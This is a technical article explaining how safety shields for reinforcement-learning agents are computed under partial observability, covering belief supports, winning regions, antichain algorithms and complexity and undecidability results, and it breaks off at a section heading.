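# Shielding reinforcement learning agents under partial observability

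## Shields, hidden states and belief supports

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a reward after each one, and gradually learns a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward. An agent that learns only from experience finds out that an action is harmful by taking it, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a road. One way to prevent this is a shield, a filter that restricts the agent to a set of allowed actions at each step. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment. Most shields are designed for agents that see the true state of their environment. Shielding under partial observability deals with agents that do not, such as a robot with a short-range sensor, which must act on what it has observed so far.

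### When the agent sees the state

For the fully observed case, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an older idea for enforcing rules on running software to learning agents. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states and gives the probabilities of the next states that each action can lead to. Some states are unsafe, such as a collision. To build the shield, an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if every available action might lead to an unsafe or dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are safe, and in each of them the shield allows all actions that can lead only to safe states, and no others. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield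 must intervene early. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the guarantee is relative to the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield offers no protection against it.

### Adding a sensor to the model

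A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose states the agent cannot see. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a probability distribution over initial states. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and O(z | s′, a) is the probability of receiving observation z on arriving in s′ by action a. Each action in each state also has a reward, which the learner uses but which plays no part in the safety question.

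Papers differ on what an observation may depend on. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses the form above, which includes the action. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) attaches one fixed observation to each state. The difference is mostly notational, because adding states that record the latest sensor reading lets the second kind of model describe the same situations as the first.

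A policy for a POMDP takes the history, meaning all observations and actions so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next action. It cannot use the state as input, so when a history is consistent with two different states, the policy returns the same distribution in both. Nearly every difficulty in shielding such agents comes from this restriction.

### The fork example

In this example, a corridor ends in a fork, and a hazard is equally likely to be in the left or right branch. The hazard never moves, and the agent starts in the corridor without knowing which branch holds it. The agent can look or go forward. Looking leaves it in place and produces a reading, "left" or "right". Going forward brings it to the fork, where it must immediately turn left or right and cannot look, wait or go back. One turn leads into the hazard and the other to the goal, and both end the run.

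That makes six states: the corridor with the hazard on the left (C-left) or right (C-right), the fork with the hazard on the left (F-left) or right (F-right), *crash*, and *goal*.

| State | Action | Next state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-left | look | C-left | "left" (exact look); "left" with probability 0.85, "right" with 0.15 (noisy look) |
| C-right | look | C-right | "right" (exact look); "right" with probability 0.85, "left" with 0.15 (noisy look) |
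| C-left | forward | F-left | "fork" |
| C-right | forward | F-right | "fork" |
| F-left | turn left | *crash* | "crash" |
| F-left | turn right | *goal* | "goal" |
| F-right | turn left | *goal* | "goal" |
| F-right | turn right | *crash* | "crash" |

The example has two versions, one with the exact look and one with the noisy look. The noisy readings are independent of each other. The figure of 0.85 comes from the tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise in which an agent listens at two doors and then opens one, knowing that a tiger is behind one of them. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) still uses this problem as a test environment, with the same 0.85. In that version, opening a door places the tiger behind a random door again and the game continues, with a penalty of 100 if the agent opened the tiger's door, whereas the fork has no next round.

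An agent that sees the state can safely go forward in both C-left and C-right, because it will then turn right in C-left and left in C-right. A shield that assumes the agent sees the state would therefore allow "forward" in both. The same shield would let an agent that has not looked go forward to the fork, where it would have to guess which way to turn.

### Beliefs and belief supports

The most that an agent can extract from its history is a belief: for each state, the probability of being in it, given everything done and observed so far. After an action a and an observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

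b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum over all states s gives the probability of having moved to s′, before accounting for the observation. We multiply this by O(z | s′, a), the probability of observing z after action a leads to s′. Dividing by N, the total of these products over all s′, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

At the start of the fork example, the belief is 0.5 on C-left and 0.5 on C-right. If the agent takes a noisy look and reads "left", the sums are still 0.5 each, because looking doesn't change the state. Multiplying each sum by the probability of reading "left" in that state gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for C-left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for C-right. These add up to N = 0.5, and dividing by N gives a new belief of 0.85 on C-left and 0.15 on C-right. (*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) works through the same step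 for the tiger problem.) A second "left" would raise C-left to about 0.97, while a "right" would return the belief to 0.5 on each.

The belief support is what remains if one throws the numbers away: the set of states with positive probability, in other words the states that the agent cannot rule out. It has an update of its own, which Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write out as a set. With observations that may depend on the action, it reads:

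B′ = { s′ : O(z | s′, a) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

The new support contains every state that the action could lead to from somewhere in the old support B and that could have produced the observation. In the fork example, the support starts as {C-left, C-right}. An exact look that reads "left" rules out C-right, leaving {C-left}. A noisy look that reads "left" rules out neither state, because C-right produces that reading 15% of the time. More noisy looks don't shrink the support either. After ten readings of "left" in a row, the belief in C-right is about 3 in 100 million, but the support still contains both states.

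The support loses a great deal of information, but some safety questions do not depend on what is lost. Junges and colleagues explain that if the aim is to avoid some states with probability one and reach others with probability one, then for two beliefs with the same support, the aim is achievable from both or from neither. There are infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, although the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Updating the support also depends only on which probabilities are positive, so a model that lists the possible transitions without their probabilities is enough.

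### Three promises

A reach-avoid specification names a set of states, AVOID, that the agent must never enter and a set, REACH, that it must eventually enter. At the fork, AVOID is {*crash*} and REACH is {*goal*}. The literature uses "safe" for three different promises that a shield's designer might make about these sets.

Plain safety means that no possible run enters AVOID. In a finite model, this is equivalent to the probability of entering AVOID being zero, because a run that enters AVOID does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. An agent can easily be safe by standing in the corridor and looking forever.

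Almost-sure reaching also requires the agent to enter REACH with probability one. Junges and colleagues call a policy winning if it does this and enters AVOID with probability zero, and they distinguish "with probability one" from "in every run". A variant of the tiger problem in *Revelations* (2024) illustrates the difference. Each time the agent listens, it has a 5% chance of receiving a signal that reveals the tiger's location with certainty; otherwise it gets only a fallible hint. An agent that listens until the decisive signal comes and then opens the right door never meets the tiger. The signal could fail to come in some run, but the probability of still waiting after n attempts is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. The policy is therefore winning, even though no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to be enough.

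Bounded risk is the weakest of the three with respect to AVOID, requiring only that the probability of a violation stay below a threshold. Designers use it when absolute safety would forbid nearly everything. A shield that tests each action separately against a threshold may not keep the risk of the whole run below that threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the standard probabilistic shields do not, even for agents that see the state.

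In the fork with the exact look, the agent can stay safe and reach the goal almost surely by looking once, going forward and turning away from the hazard. With the noisy look, going forward always carries some risk, so the agent can stay safe only by never leaving the corridor, and it cannot reach the goal almost surely without a crash. It can still bound the risk. If it keeps looking until one side leads by two readings, then goes forward and turns the other way, it crashes with probability about 0.03 and otherwise reaches the goal.

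### Why memory is not enough

An obvious way to handle hidden states is to give the learner a memory. A recurrent neural network carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next, so it can in principle base its choice on the whole history. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) accept that such networks can learn good policies with enough data, but deny that this gives any guarantee during or after learning.

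During learning, the network's memory starts out untrained and learns from crashes. An agent that picks every action at random will eventually go forward, and will then turn the wrong way half the time, whatever it remembers from looking. After learning, the rewards have pushed the network towards high returns on the histories it met in training. This doesn't guarantee that its memory distinguishes every pair of histories that call for different actions, or that it gives unsafe actions a probability of exactly zero. If the reward for speed is large enough, a policy with a small risk of crashing may even have a higher expected return than a safe one, so a learner that works correctly can settle on it.

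Replacing the *learned* memory with a correct one would not remove the weakness. Even if the agent receives the exact belief support at every step, and so knows which states are possible before its first look, it can still choose "forward". Carr and colleagues point out that a state estimate is based on the history and does not predict the future. It can help indirectly. In their example, switching on a light is useful and harmless except when there is a gas leak, and a learner that can tell the two situations apart will learn the exception sooner, but only after making the mistake.

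### The estimator and the shield

Carr and colleagues therefore add two parts to the learner, a state estimator and a shield, both computed from the model rather than learned. The state estimator takes the history and returns the current belief support by applying the support update once per step. The shield takes that support and returns a set of allowed actions. This makes it a permissive policy, whereas an ordinary deterministic policy would return a single action. At each step, the estimator updates the support using the new observation, the shield looks up the allowed actions, and the learner picks any one of them. The learner may also receive the support as an extra input, though the guarantee does not require this.

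A support is winning if some policy satisfies the specification from there, and a winning region is a set of such supports. In the shield defined by Junges and colleagues, an action may be allowed in a winning support only if every support that could follow, under any observation, lies in the winning region. The estimator does not look ahead, so the shield relies entirely on the winning region to account for the future. Computing that region is the computationally demanding part.

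At the fork with the exact look, the shield allows "look" and blocks "forward" in the support {C-left, C-right}, because "forward" leads to {F-left, F-right}, where either turn might be the wrong one. Once a look has reduced the support to {C-left} or {C-right}, the shield allows both actions. In {F-left} it allows only the right turn, and in {F-right} only the left. An agent under this shield cannot crash, even before it has learned anything, but it can keep looking at a hazard it has already located. The shield removes actions and does not push the agent towards the goal, so almost-sure reaching also needs an assumption about the learner, roughly that it keeps trying every allowed action from time to time.

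## Solving the safety problem over what the agent knows

Researchers were computing winning regions for games with hidden information long before reinforcement learning agents had shields. They modeled the problem as a game between the agent and an adversarial environment. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) studied games in which part of each position is private to one player. It reduces such a game to a larger one with nothing hidden, in which each position is a set of states that the agent cannot rule out. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) extended this subset construction from safety to a wide class of other objectives.

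### A game with nothing hidden

The original game has a finite set of states, a start state, a finite set of actions and a list of possible transitions, without probabilities. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the transitions that action allows from the current state. The agent then receives the observation for the new state. Chatterjee and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one observation and that every action leads somewhere from every state. The first assumption only affects notation, as it did for POMDPs. The second rules out no important cases, because an action that makes no sense in some state, such as turning in the corridor, can lead to an extra losing state.

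The positions of the new game are belief supports, which this literature calls the agent's knowledge. When the agent plays an action, the support update gives one possible next support for each observation that could follow, and the environment chooses one of these supports. The agent sees the observation, so it always knows its position in the new game. A position is unsafe if it contains even one AVOID state, because the agent might be in that state.

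An algorithm can now work backwards, as it does for an agent that sees the state. It starts from all supports that contain no AVOID state and repeatedly removes those from which the agent has no good action left:

W₀ = { B : B contains no AVOID state }

Wᵢ₊₁ = { B in Wᵢ : for some action a, every support that can follow B under a is in Wᵢ }

Each round can only remove supports, and a game with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so eventually a round removes none and the algorithm stops. The remaining supports form the winning region W for plain safety, and the shield allows the actions that cannot lead out of W.

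### The fork, support by support

The six states of the fork example have 63 nonempty subsets. Most of these never occur, because the agent can always tell the corridor, the fork, *crash* and *goal* apart. With the exact look, eight supports remain.

| Support | What can follow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| {C-left, C-right} | look: {C-left} or {C-right}; forward: {F-left, F-right} | stays, with "look" |
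| {C-left} | look: {C-left}; forward: {F-left} | stays, with both actions |
| {C-right} | look: {C-right}; forward: {F-right} | stays, with both actions |
| {F-left, F-right} | turn left: {*crash*} or {*goal*}; turn right: {*crash*} or {*goal*} | removed in round 1 |
| {F-left} | turn left: {*crash*}; turn right: {*goal*} | stays, with "turn right" |
| {F-right} | turn left: {*goal*}; turn right: {*crash*} | stays, with "turn left" |
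| {*crash*} | the run is over | removed at the start |
| {*goal*} | the run is over | stays |

W₀ excludes only {*crash*}. Round 1 then removes {F-left, F-right}, since {*crash*} can follow either turn. This makes "forward" unsafe in {C-left, C-right}, but "look" is still available there, so round 2 removes nothing and six supports remain. If the model had no "look" action, round 2 would remove {C-left, C-right} too. The agent would then be unable to guarantee safety from its first move, even though it starts two steps away from any hazard.

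### Why checking each state separately fails

Another method takes less computation. It uses a perfect-perception shield, which is computed from only the six states and not the sets. While the agent runs, the method tracks its support and allows only the actions that the shield allows in every state of the support. This seems like it should work, because each allowed action is safe wherever the agent might be.

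Intersecting the allowed actions is not enough at the fork. The perfect-perception shield, which assumes that the agent sees the state, allows "forward" in both corridor states, so the intersection also contains "forward". If the agent takes it, the support becomes {F-left, F-right}. These two states have no allowed turn in common, so the intersection is empty and the agent has a stuck run, in which the shield blocks every action.

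For an agent that sees the state, an action is allowed if it has some safe continuation from that state, and the continuation may differ from one state to the next. But an agent that cannot tell the states apart needs one continuation that is safe for all of them. Junges and colleagues make a related point about combining policies. If one policy wins from support B and another from support C, a third policy wins from both, since the agent knows which support it has and can follow the matching policy. This fails for single states because the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Two winning supports can safely be merged into one if the same policy wins from each.

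If an action keeps the agent inside W from a support B, it is also safe from each state in B for an agent that observes the state, since that agent has strictly more information. The intersection therefore never blocks an action that the exact shield would allow. Its only error is that it allows too much, and no tuning of the perfect-perception shield for individual states can fix that without also blocking "forward" in {C-left}, where it is harmless.

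### Why the fixpoint is correct

The fork is small enough to check by eye. In general, one has to show that the agent can stay safe when starting from every support in W, and from none of the supports the algorithm removed.

If the starting support is in W, and the agent tracks its support and plays only actions that the shield allows, then every later support is also in W. The true state belongs to the support at the start. If it belongs to the support before an action, then the new state is one that the action could lead to, and it has the observation that the agent just received, so the updated support contains it. The true state therefore always belongs to the current support. Since no support in W contains an AVOID state, the true state is never in AVOID, whatever the environment does.

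Now consider any strategy for the agent and a starting support that the algorithm removed. If the support contains an AVOID state, the agent may already be in that state. Otherwise, the algorithm removed the support in some round i because, for every action, it had already removed at least one support that can follow. Whichever action the strategy picks, the environment can choose an observation that leads to such a support. The same reasoning applies to that support, which the algorithm removed in an earlier round, so after at most i steps the support contains an AVOID state, u.

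This shows only that the agent considers u possible. To construct a real run that ends in u, we can trace backwards. The state u is in the last support because some state in the previous support can lead to it. That state has a predecessor in turn, and so on back to a possible starting state. The run through these states produces exactly the observations chosen above. Because the strategy depends only on observations, it makes the assumed choices along this run, and the run enters AVOID.

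This argument does not require the agent to notice that it has entered AVOID. Chatterjee and colleagues' general result does require objectives whose outcome can be determined from the observations, and they warn that hidden objectives are harder to solve. They also had to extend Reif's proof, because a safety violation occurs after finitely many steps, while some other objectives can fail only over an infinite run, and constructing that run takes a separate argument.

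### Why probabilities do not matter for safety

The argument so far treats the environment as an opponent. In a POMDP its transitions are random, but this makes no difference for safety. The first half of the proof does not depend on how the environment chooses transitions. The run in the second half is finite, so it still has positive probability when transitions are random.

Randomising does not help the agent either. If its strategy tosses a coin between two actions in a removed support, each action can lead to a support that was removed earlier, so the agent still has a positive probability of reaching AVOID. Chatterjee and colleagues express this by saying that, for safety objectives, sure winning (staying safe in every run) coincides with almost-sure winning (staying safe with probability 1).

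A partial model has no probabilities, but its list of transitions can still be wrong. If it includes a transition that never happens, the supports become larger than necessary and the shield blocks more actions. Omitting a transition that does happen is more serious, because the true state can drop out of the support, and then the first half of the proof no longer holds.

### Reaching a goal is different

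No finite run proves that an agent will *never* reach its goal, so a strategy can reach the goal with probability 1 without guaranteeing it. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The environment moves to one of two states that look alike, and the agent must then choose between two actions. The hidden state determines which action leads to the target and which leads back to the start. Against any deterministic strategy, the environment can work out the agent's next choice and always move to the state where that choice is wrong, so the agent has no sure win. If the agent tosses a fair coin each time, it guesses right half the time regardless of what the environment does. The chance of n wrong guesses in a row is then 1 in 2ⁿ, so the agent reaches the target almost surely, that is, with probability 1.

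The subset construction gives the wrong answer for this game. Once states are merged into sets, either outcome can follow either choice, so the environment can wait for the agent's guess and then declare it wrong. In the original game, the environment had to commit to a state before the agent guessed. For almost-sure winning, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore use a different construction, whose positions pair the support with the true state. The agent must behave identically in all pairs with the same support.

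A POMDP doesn't need this extra machinery, because its random outcomes don't depend on anyone's guess. Junges and colleagues keep supports as the positions and treat the observations as random. The calculation must then also remove any support from which no sequence of allowed actions could lead into REACH, even with lucky outcomes. Each such removal may make more actions unsafe, so the algorithm alternates between the two kinds of removal until neither finds anything to remove. In the fork with the exact look, the same six supports remain.

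Randomising can still be useful when the environment behaves randomly, because it can substitute for memory. Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors and doesn't know which is real. The dummy never opens, and the real door jams half the time. A failed push rules out neither possibility, so the support stays the same. A deterministic policy that depends only on the support therefore keeps pushing the same door, and the agent never gets out if that door is the dummy. Choosing a door at random before each push gets the agent out almost surely. Alternating between the doors does too, but the agent then has to remember which door it pushed last, which it can't tell from the support.

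Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs (Full Version)*, use a policy that picks uniformly at random among the allowed actions. They also prove that a policy loses its almost-sure guarantee if it gives positive probability to a blocked action in a support it can reach. A shield built from the full winning region therefore excludes no winning policy. It blocks only actions that the specification rules out, given the model and what the agent knows.

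### Storing only the largest sets

The computation is slow because there are so many supports, and for some problems no method can avoid exponential time. But W has a regular structure that saves a great deal of space. If the agent can win from a support, it can also win from every nonempty subset of it. Suppose B is a nonempty subset of C and the agent has a winning strategy for C. Anything that can happen from B can also happen from C, so an agent with support B can ignore its extra knowledge and play as if its support were C.

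So the largest winning sets determine all the others. At the fork, {C-left, C-right} makes {C-left} and {C-right} redundant, so four sets represent all six survivors. The saving grows quickly with the size of the support. A winning support of 20 states has over a million nonempty subsets, all of them winning, and a program needs to store only the support itself.

A collection in which no set contains another is an antichain. *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, 2006) showed how to carry out the entire backward calculation on antichains, without first building the game over supports. Write next(B, a, o) for the support that follows B after action a and observation o. One round takes an antichain Q to

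Pre(Q) consists of the largest sets B such that, for some action a and every observation o, next(B, a, o) is contained in some set in Q.

This definition replaces the earlier one's membership condition with containment because Q represents all the subsets of its members. Different observations may lead to sets contained in different members of Q, but the agent has to use the same action throughout B because it chooses before it sees the observation. The algorithm starts with an antichain whose only member is the set of all states and applies the operation until the antichain stops changing.

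De Wulf and colleagues work through a small game by hand. Leaving out the intermediate states where the environment moves, the game has states 1, 2, 3 and *Bad*, and the agent starts in 2 or 3. In state 1, action *a* leads to 2 or 3. In state 2, action *b* leads to 1, and in state 3, action *a* leads to 1. The other action is wrong in each case, and the agent loses in *Bad*, where it has no actions. The sensor gives one of two readings. The first is possible in states 1 and 2, and the second in states 1 and 3, so a single reading never identifies state 1.

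| Round | Antichain, with a suitable action for each set | Winning supports it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} with *a* | 7 |
| 2 | {1, 3} with *a*; {2} with *b* | 4 |
| 3 | {1} with *a*; {2} with *b*; {3} with *a* | 3 |

Round 1 requires only that the agent have an action to play, which excludes *Bad*. Round 2 requires that it not land in *Bad* on the next step, which separates state 2 from the others. The set {1, 3} survives round 2 because *a* is the right action in both states. But *a* leads to 1, 2 or 3, and if the agent then gets the first reading, it could be in either 1 or 2, which require different actions. No set in the antichain contains {1, 2}, so round 3 splits {1, 3}. Playing *a* from {1, 3} is the same mistake as playing "forward" at the fork, but it takes one more round to detect. Round 4 changes nothing. The agent can win because its initial reading shows whether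 it starts in {2} or {3}, and both are in the region. It must remember the past, because the reading shared by states 1 and 2 doesn't determine whether to play *a* or *b*.

The table also shows the method's weak point. As the region shrinks from seven supports to three, the antichain grows from one set to three. An antichain saves space when it consists of a few large winning sets. In bad cases it saves little. With 20 states, for example, an antichain can have 184,756 sets, none containing another.

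A shield can use an antichain directly while the agent runs, without a table of all the supports. It computes the supports that could follow each action and allows the action if every one of them is a subset of a stored set. Junges and colleagues store winning supports this way, keeping only the largest ones for each observation, as bit strings with one bit per state.

### What the tools achieved

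De Wulf and colleagues prove that on some families of games Reif's construction takes exponential time while theirs takes polynomial time. This result does not show how the two compare on typical games, and their construction also takes exponential time in the worst case. Its second advantage is that the sets in an antichain may be infinite, provided that a program can describe them. They tested this on a cooling system with a continuous temperature, using HyTech, an existing program for verifying systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour.

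In that example, the temperature starts at 300, and the environment secretly picks a slow mode, which cools by 9 to 10 degrees per time unit, or a fast one, which cools by 25 to 30. The controller must stop the system with one action in slow mode, once the temperature is at most 280, and with a different action in fast mode, once it is at most 270. Its only sensor reads "high" above 285, "low" below 280, and either one from 280 to 285. After one time unit, the temperature is at least 290 in slow mode and at most 275 in fast mode, so the second reading reveals the mode, and the controller has to remember it. HyTech computed the antichain and used it to compute a finite controller that does this.

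The first dedicated tool, *Alpaga* (Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009), followed a few years later. It handles safety, reachability and conditions on what happens infinitely often. The bottleneck is the predecessor operation, whose running time probably grows exponentially with the number of observations, since the program may have to choose a different containing set for each. Alpaga performs this step with binary decision diagrams, which represent large collections of bit strings as compact graphs. It returns a strategy as a ranked list of sets, each with an action. To play, the agent finds the lowest-ranked set that contains its current support and takes the action listed there.

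The most substantial result that Berwanger and colleagues describe is a protocol for two processes that share a resource. The processes may not use the resource at the same time, neither may wait forever, and each has variables that the other cannot see. Alpaga's solution matches Peterson's algorithm, a textbook answer to this problem. The sample run in their manual took about 0.02 seconds, but the game had only three states, so this does not show how the tool performs on large games.

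Antichains have since been used outside games. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games (Long Version)* (2025) lists uses in comparing the languages of automata, checking whether any program can meet a given specification, and solving logical formulas with quantifiers, and it applies antichains to games in which a player does not know how many opponents it has. For POMDPs, Junges and colleagues built the full game over supports with decision diagrams, but this compact representation generally did not prevent exponential growth. Their faster method therefore uses a satisfiability solver to look for winning policies without building that game.

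## Which safety questions can be decided, and how hard they are

The exponential growth that these tools ran into comes from the problem rather than their design. When the state is hidden, any algorithm that decides whether safety is certain needs at least exponential time in the worst case. For some questions about probabilities, no algorithm exists. Small changes in the wording of a specification determine which case applies.

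Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input, which here is the full list of states, actions, observations and transitions. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. For a problem in NP, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take longer. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need more than polynomial time. Most researchers expect the same of NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. A question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input, however long it runs.

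### Safety with probability one

Deciding whether the agent can avoid AVOID with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether it can also reach REACH with probability one. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) explain both results in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*. They credit the safety result to earlier work on games and the reachability algorithm to Baier, Bertrand and Größer, and they add the proof that reachability is EXPTIME-hard. Both questions are in P if the agent sees the state.

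The upper bound holds because the backward calculation takes time polynomial in the number of supports, which is at most 2ⁿ − 1 for n states.

The proof of the lower bound turns a computation on an alternating Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape of m cells, into a safety problem. A friend, who wants the machine to accept its input, picks the next move at some steps, and an opponent picks it at the others. Deciding whether the friend can win is EXPTIME-complete when the tape length is polynomial in the size of the input. In the safety problem, the agent makes the friend's moves, and random transitions replace the opponent's.

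The tape is difficult to encode because even with two symbols it has 2^m possible contents, too many for a model with one state for each. Each hidden state therefore records the position and current symbol of a single cell. The position is chosen at random at the start of the run and never revealed to the agent. The agent sees where the machine's head is and must announce the symbol under it at each step. If the head is on the recorded cell and the announcement is wrong, the run enters AVOID. A false announcement about any other cell is not detected, but the agent doesn't know which cell is recorded, so its first false announcement leads to AVOID with probability 1/m. To be safe with probability one, the agent must therefore announce every symbol correctly, and it then enters AVOID only if the machine rejects.

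This model has polynomially many states, but a support contains one state for each tape cell, and together these states encode the entire tape. A step counter guarantees that the machine stops, so avoiding rejection is equivalent to reaching acceptance, and the construction covers both questions.

Random transitions can replace the opponent because, as with plain safety, they reproduce any finite sequence of its moves with positive probability. In the proof by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, the lower bound on that probability shrinks like (1/n)^(2ⁿ), where n is the number of states. With ten states, it is 1 in 10^1024. The problem is hard partly because the agent must rule out events this unlikely.

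### How much the agent may have to remember

The same paper gives a small example in which the agent must count very far. The run enters one of several loops at random. The loops have different prime lengths, and all states look alike. One action, "tick", moves one step around the loop. The other, "exit", leads to the goal from the last state of a loop and to a dead end from anywhere else. The agent doesn't know which loop it is in, so it can exit safely only when it would be in the last state of every loop. That first happens when the number of ticks equals the product of the primes. With the first eight primes, the loops have 77 states in total, and the agent must tick 9,699,690 times. A policy with fewer memory values than that repeats one before the count is complete, so it either never exits or risks exiting too early, even if it randomises.

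Plain safety can require just as much memory. In the safety version, the agent has to avoid a forbidden action at the end of each loop, and every step in a loop has an even chance of sending it back to a visible start. The agent needs the full count only if it stays in the loops for millions of steps in a row, which is so unlikely that a designer who could tolerate even a minute risk would not need the counter.

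Even when a shield needs exponential memory, its state estimator can easily store the current support, which takes one bit per state. Similarly, a counter up to 9,699,690 fits into 24 bits. The winning region, however, may not fit into a computer's memory because it covers all the supports.

The time an agent needs to reach its goal can be a more serious obstacle. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues studied agents that incur a positive cost at each step and must reach the goal almost surely. They proved that even the lowest achievable expected cost can be doubly exponential in the number of states, so a guarantee of reaching the goal almost surely may be correct but of no practical use.

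### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the latest observation. Deciding whether some memoryless policy satisfies a reach-avoid specification with probability 1 is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess which actions the policy plays with positive probability after each observation, then check the resulting Markov chain in polynomial time.

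The hardness follows from 3SAT, the problem of finding truth values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". The corresponding POMDP picks a clause at random, hidden from the agent, and presents its three variables one after another. The agent observes only the name of the current variable and answers "true" or "false". An answer that makes the clause true leads to the goal, and three answers that don't lead to a crash. A memoryless agent that never randomises gives the same answer every time it sees a variable, so its policy is an assignment of truth values. It is certain to reach the goal exactly if that assignment satisfies all the clauses. Randomising between "true" and "false" doesn't help, since both answers would have to be safe.

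*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related problem, with rewards over a fixed number of steps, is NP-complete for policies that see only the latest observation and the current time step.

But the designer learns little from a "no" answer to this easier question. At the fork with the exact look, no memoryless policy can reach the goal without risking a crash, because the observation at the fork is the same in both states, but an agent that remembers one reading can.

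### A fixed number of steps

Deciding whether a policy can earn a given expected reward within H steps is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs, NP-complete if the agent observes nothing, and in P if it sees the state, according to Bovy and colleagues' summary of 1987 results by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. With a penalty of 1 for entering AVOID, the problem becomes deciding whether the agent can keep the probability of a violation within H steps below a threshold.

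An algorithm can explore the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, which takes a long time but little memory. If an agent observes nothing, its plan is a single list of H actions, which a program can guess and check. The POMDP problem is no easier when no risk is allowed, because the hardness proof converts a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" into a POMDP in which the agent can avoid every penalty if and only if the formula is true.

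These results assume that H is at most polynomial in the size of the model. An H of 2ⁿ can be written in only about n bits, and plain safety over 2ⁿ steps is the same as safety forever, because the backward calculation ends within 2ⁿ rounds.

Bovy and colleagues also studied whether the problem becomes easier when the state is occasionally revealed to the agent. If the agent observes nothing between these reveals, the problem becomes NP-complete. If it receives other observations in between, the problem remains PSPACE-hard, even if each step has a 50% chance of revealing the state. This is because the state can still stay hidden for all H steps, and an agent that must never incur a penalty has to be prepared for that.

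### Reaching the goal with high probability

At the fork with the noisy look, the crash probability falls from about 3% to about 1 in 5,800 if the agent waits for a lead of five readings instead of two, and longer leads lower it further. The probability of reaching the goal can therefore come as close to one as the designer likes, but no policy makes it equal to one. Researchers call this limit-sure winning. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether the agent can win in this sense.

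Their result concerns probabilistic automata, which are POMDPs with a single observation and a set of accepting states. The agent learns nothing from its observations, so a deterministic policy is a list of actions, known as a word. It is undecidable whether some word leads to an accepting state with probability greater than 1/2. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues also use this fact in their proofs about costs.

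The trouble arises because a belief over very few states can store an unlimited amount of information. Take two hidden states, A and B, and let x be the probability of B. Suppose the action "0" moves half of B's probability to A, so that x becomes x/2, and the action "1" moves half of A's probability to B, so that x becomes (x + 1)/2. The binary expansion of x then lists all the digits played so far, latest first. The support stays at {A, B} once the agent has played a "1", so an algorithm that works with supports has finitely many cases to examine, but whether x meets a threshold can depend on every digit.

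To get from automata to limit-sure reaching, let the agent play in rounds. In each round it spells out a word n times, and the automaton starts afresh each time. A hidden coin decides what the round tests. On heads, the run goes to the goal if the automaton accepts all n times. On tails, it goes to a dead end if the automaton rejects all n times. Otherwise a new round begins. If the automaton accepts the word with probability x, an agent that repeats the same round forever reaches the goal with probability

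xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ)

For x = 0.51, this is about 0.98 when n = 100 and 0.9997 when n = 200, and it tends to one as n grows. If no word has x above 1/2, the dead end is at least as likely as the goal in every round, whatever mixture of words the agent spells out, so the agent reaches the goal with probability at most 1/2. A program that could decide limit-sure reaching could therefore also answer the undecidable question about automata.

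The construction also rules out approximation. The best achievable probability is either 1 or at most 1/2, so a program that could compute it with an error below 1/4 could tell the two cases apart. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved a similar result in 2003. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, describe it as a proof that no algorithm can distinguish values above 2/3 from values below 1/3.

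A program can still compute the best probability of reaching the goal within H steps. This is a lower bound on the best probability without a time limit, and it rises towards that value as H grows. But there is no general way to determine when the bound is close.

### Keeping the risk low forever

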